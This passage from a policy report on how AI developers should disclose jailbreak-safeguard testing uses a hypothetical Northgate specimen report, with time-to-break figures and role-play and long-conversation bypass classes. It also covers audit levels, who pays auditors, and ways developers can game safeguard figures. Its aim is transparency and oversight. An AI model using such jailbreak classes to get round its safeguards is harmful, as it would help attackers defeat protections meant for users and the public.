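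The last column isn't part of the report. It gives the reason for each field.

| Field | Northgate's entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Should block malware and attacks on systems without the owner's permission. Should allow debugging, patching and log analysis. Also blocks some vulnerability scanning as a safety margin. | After a jailbreak, Northgate can claim it never meant to block the answer. |
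| Version and dates | Larkspur 2.0, chat app and API. Classifier 7: tests ran October 5–23. Classifier 8, with repairs, now in use: tests ran October 26–30. | Readers credit today's system with an older system's results. |
| Testers | Four specialists from a contracted firm, each of whom had already broken two leading models. They could read the blocking rules and see which layer stopped each attempt. No bans. 480 hours on classifier 7 and 60 on classifier 8. | A long time-to-break could mean strong safeguards or weak testers. |
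| Time-to-break | A universal jailbreak gets useful answers to at least 75% of 80 set requests. Classifier 7: four found, one per 120 hours (95% range 47 to 440). Classifier 8: the old four no longer qualify and testers found no new one, which supports an average of at least 20 hours. | Readers know the safeguard can fail but not how much work that takes. |
| Success rates | Automated attacks on classifier 8, 200 harmful requests. One try each: 3% answered (range 1% to 6%). 100 tries each: 11% answered at least once (7% to 16%). | A low rate on single tries hides what a persistent attacker can get. |
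| Harmless requests blocked | 0.4% of 5,000 ordinary coding requests and 9% of 500 requests from security professionals. | A system that refuses almost everything looks excellent. |
| Bypass classes | Role-play (two of the four jailbreaks): fixed. Long conversations (one): fixed. Third class (one): now works only on a few tasks, repair due December 4. | Nobody can check later whether the repairs worked. |
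| Not tested | Languages other than English, images, long agentic tasks, bans and account monitoring. | Readers assume the tests covered everything. |
| Withheld | Working prompts, a description of the third class, and what triggers an account review. A government institute and an independent auditor have seen all of it. | Outsiders can't tell a dangerous detail from an embarrassing one. |

The range around 120 hours is wide because the estimate comes from only four jailbreaks. Classifier 8's figure of 20 hours is low because testers spent only 60 hours on it, not because the repairs made it weaker. Northgate may be tempted to advertise the 120-hour figure, which applies to a classifier it no longer uses.

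Other testers can use the list of untested conditions to decide what to test next. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites early evidence that safety can be worse in languages other than English. It is unclear whether the model, the classifiers or both cause this, so the Forum advises testing the model and the finished product separately. Until someone runs those tests on Larkspur in other languages, its figures apply only to attackers who write in English.

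### How the specimen compares with existing standards

The closest model for such a report is STREAM, a checklist for presenting tests of dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria in six groups and draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

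Several of the criteria also suit safeguards. A developer has to give the exact model version, the number of test questions, the safeguards running during the test, the uncertainty in the results and how the graders worked. Everything must also be in one document. Anthropic's disclosures about Fable 5 would lose points under that rule because they are spread across a launch announcement, later statements and a system card.

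But STREAM covers benchmarks that test a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. It doesn't cover attacker hours, wrongly blocked requests or bypass classes, and McCaslin and colleagues say that meeting it isn't enough for red-teaming.

STREAM's criteria also call for a developer to state which results would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those limits before running the test. The specimen lacks this, so Northgate should publish the time-to-break it required for release. It should also report serious disagreements about what the results mean, which is another STREAM criterion.

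No 2026 standard seems to do the same job for safeguards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closest on honesty, since it has developers disclose unreported tests of earlier versions and any legal or strategic limits on publication, but it covers AI evaluations in general. The Minimal Standard from Timm and colleagues covers safeguards, but it sets a level of strength to reach rather than a reporting format. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single format for the California, New York and EU rules, but only for models that companies run internally. AISI's template does cover misuse safeguards, and a developer could combine it with STREAM's scoring.

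A perfect score on any reporting standard would not mean a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can fully meet STREAM even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. Northgate could likewise complete all nine fields for a safeguard that someone can break in ten minutes.

### Four kinds of checker

A reader of the specimen has to trust Northgate that the figures are accurate. Four kinds of organisation could produce or check the figures, and they differ in what they can see and how free they are to publish it.

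| Checker | What it can see | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | The developer | The developer |
| Contracted tester | What the contract allows, often only the model's answers, for a few weeks at most | Usually the developer | The contract, which is usually confidential |
| Government institute | Sometimes also the model's reasoning and internal documents | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
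| Independent auditor | Internal records, systems and staff, depending on the depth of the audit | Today, mostly the developer or charitable donors | The auditor writes the conclusions, and the public gets a summary or redacted version |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for independent audits, with four levels of assurance. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits.

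- **Level 1** takes weeks or a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test one system, can switch its classifiers on and off, and mostly trust what the company tells them.
- **Level 2** takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors rerun some of the company's own tests, interview staff, and check that the system they examined is the one customers use.
- **Level 3** lasts for years. Auditors can inspect any model, record or decision.
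- **Level 4** is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors, using tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be ready by mid-2026 and the top two no earlier than 2027.

A level 1 audit could repeat Northgate's automated attacks and confirm the 3% and 11% figures. It probably wouldn't reveal that Northgate had hired another team in September and left out its results. Detecting that kind of selective reporting would require a level 2 audit. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 480 hours of expert testing cost $96,000, and even the cheapest audit would cost at least three times as much as the tests it checks.

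An accurate audit of one system can also give a wrong picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe one version of this error, "portfolio blindness," in which auditors examine the flagship product and miss a riskier system elsewhere. For example, an audit of only Anthropic's public product would have found the biological filters working and missed that they weren't running on its contractor platforms.

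Bans and monitoring need a different kind of test. Auditors usually want special access, such as unlimited requests, but a tester exempt from bans can't find out how well bans work. To test bans, researchers would have to use ordinary accounts and break the terms of service, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for those who do this in good faith.

The withheld material takes much less work to check. The research organisation METR read the full version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that an independent body make a similar statement whenever a developer leaves out dangerous details.

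### Who should pay the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million advising it, before false accounts brought down both companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay auditors instead, but they don't recommend one model because there is little evidence.

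Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment published in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced random rechecks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid.

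The proposal's backers have interests of their own. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which could gain work from an audit requirement. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

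Brundage and colleagues would rely mainly on private auditors under public supervision, because most governments struggle to recruit experts and keep up with the technology. That reason is less convincing for Britain, where AISI has more than 100 technical staff, although companies can refuse it access.

It would probably be best for two parties to check a report like Northgate's. A government institute or a tester that the developer didn't choose would try to break the safeguard, since that takes rare skill. An auditor would then compare the published figures with the test logs and check that nothing important was missing.

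### When a report goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can change the classifier's threshold, the system prompt or the rules for passing requests between models without releasing a new model. They want each audit to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when those change.

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. If Northgate updated its classifier weekly, 480 hours of expert testing each time would cost about $5 million a year. A more practical schedule would match the tests to each change.

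| Event | What to repeat | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Everything | At release |
| Changed classifier, threshold or blocking rules | Known jailbreaks, automated success rates and harmless requests | When the change takes effect |
| New public bypass | Tests of that bypass and its close variants | A short notice within days, and another after the repair |
| Six months without any of these | The expert search, using the latest techniques | When testing ends |

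The second row matters because safeguards change between model releases. Timm and colleagues promise to update FAR.AI's leaderboard with each major new model, but their July biology result for Fable 5 went out of date in August, when Anthropic replaced the classifier without releasing a new model.

Developers should keep past reports online with a log of what changed and why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) studied the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear reason. It notes that without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The same problem would arise if Northgate raised its threshold for a universal jailbreak from 75% of requests to 90% in its next report. Fewer attacks would qualify, so the safeguard would seem to have improved.

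### Ways to game the figures

A developer can produce flattering numbers without making a single false statement.

**Hiring weak testers.** Inexperienced testers take longer to find a jailbreak, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. A developer can expose this by also having them test an older system that specialists have already broken, then comparing the times. Suppose the specialists took six hours and Northgate's testers need 30. Their 120 hours on Larkspur might correspond to about 24 hours of specialist work. The older system's jailbreak must still be secret, or the testers could look it up.

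Ending a test because the money has run out weakens the evidence, but ending it because a tester is close to succeeding makes the evidence misleading. Suppose that after 300 hours someone has a technique that works on 70% of requests, just short of the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. If Northgate stops there, it can truthfully report no universal jailbreak in 300 hours, and the rule of three would support an average of at least 100 hours per jailbreak, even though another afternoon of testing might have produced one. Developers should therefore fix the number of hours in advance and report the most successful technique even if it falls short of the threshold.

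A developer can make a safeguard look stronger than it is by publishing only the best test result. If a safeguard takes 100 hours to break on average, about 37% of 100-hour tests will fail to break it. A developer that hires three teams for 100 hours each therefore has about a 75% chance of getting at least one such result to publish. It can prevent suspicion of selective reporting by listing every team it hired, including those whose results it left out.

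A developer could give testers a stricter classifier than its customers get, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Auditors can catch this by sending the same requests through ordinary accounts and comparing the answers.

The best general protection is to fix the protocol before testing starts: the testers, hours, requests, thresholds and rules for stopping. A developer that doesn't want to reveal its plan yet can publish a hash, a short code computed from the plan. When it later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nothing has changed. *Evaluation Cards* includes this method. However, a developer could publish hashes of five plans and reveal only the one that suited its results. Depositing a single plan with the auditor would prevent this.

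Fixing the protocol shouldn't prevent testers from investigating unexpected results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own methods and widen their search as they learn more. Northgate could reserve 380 hours for the fixed test and 100 for open exploration, and report the results of each separately.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws would stop Northgate from publishing the specimen, but none would make it publish most of the numbers.

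California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. This rule is close to the specimen's last field. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

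*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the California approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen those checks. In 2026, California passed a law that creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has publication rules similar to California's.

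Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, including how well its safeguards work, but the public may see only a summary. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. In most cases they also need independent outside evaluators, if they can find qualified ones. METR (2025) published a template for following the code, with separate sections on the effectiveness of safeguards, external assessors and updates.

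Illinois's new law goes further than California's or New York's on verification. It requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. OpenAI has endorsed a proposal to require outside safety reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

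Some audits may begin sooner. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.
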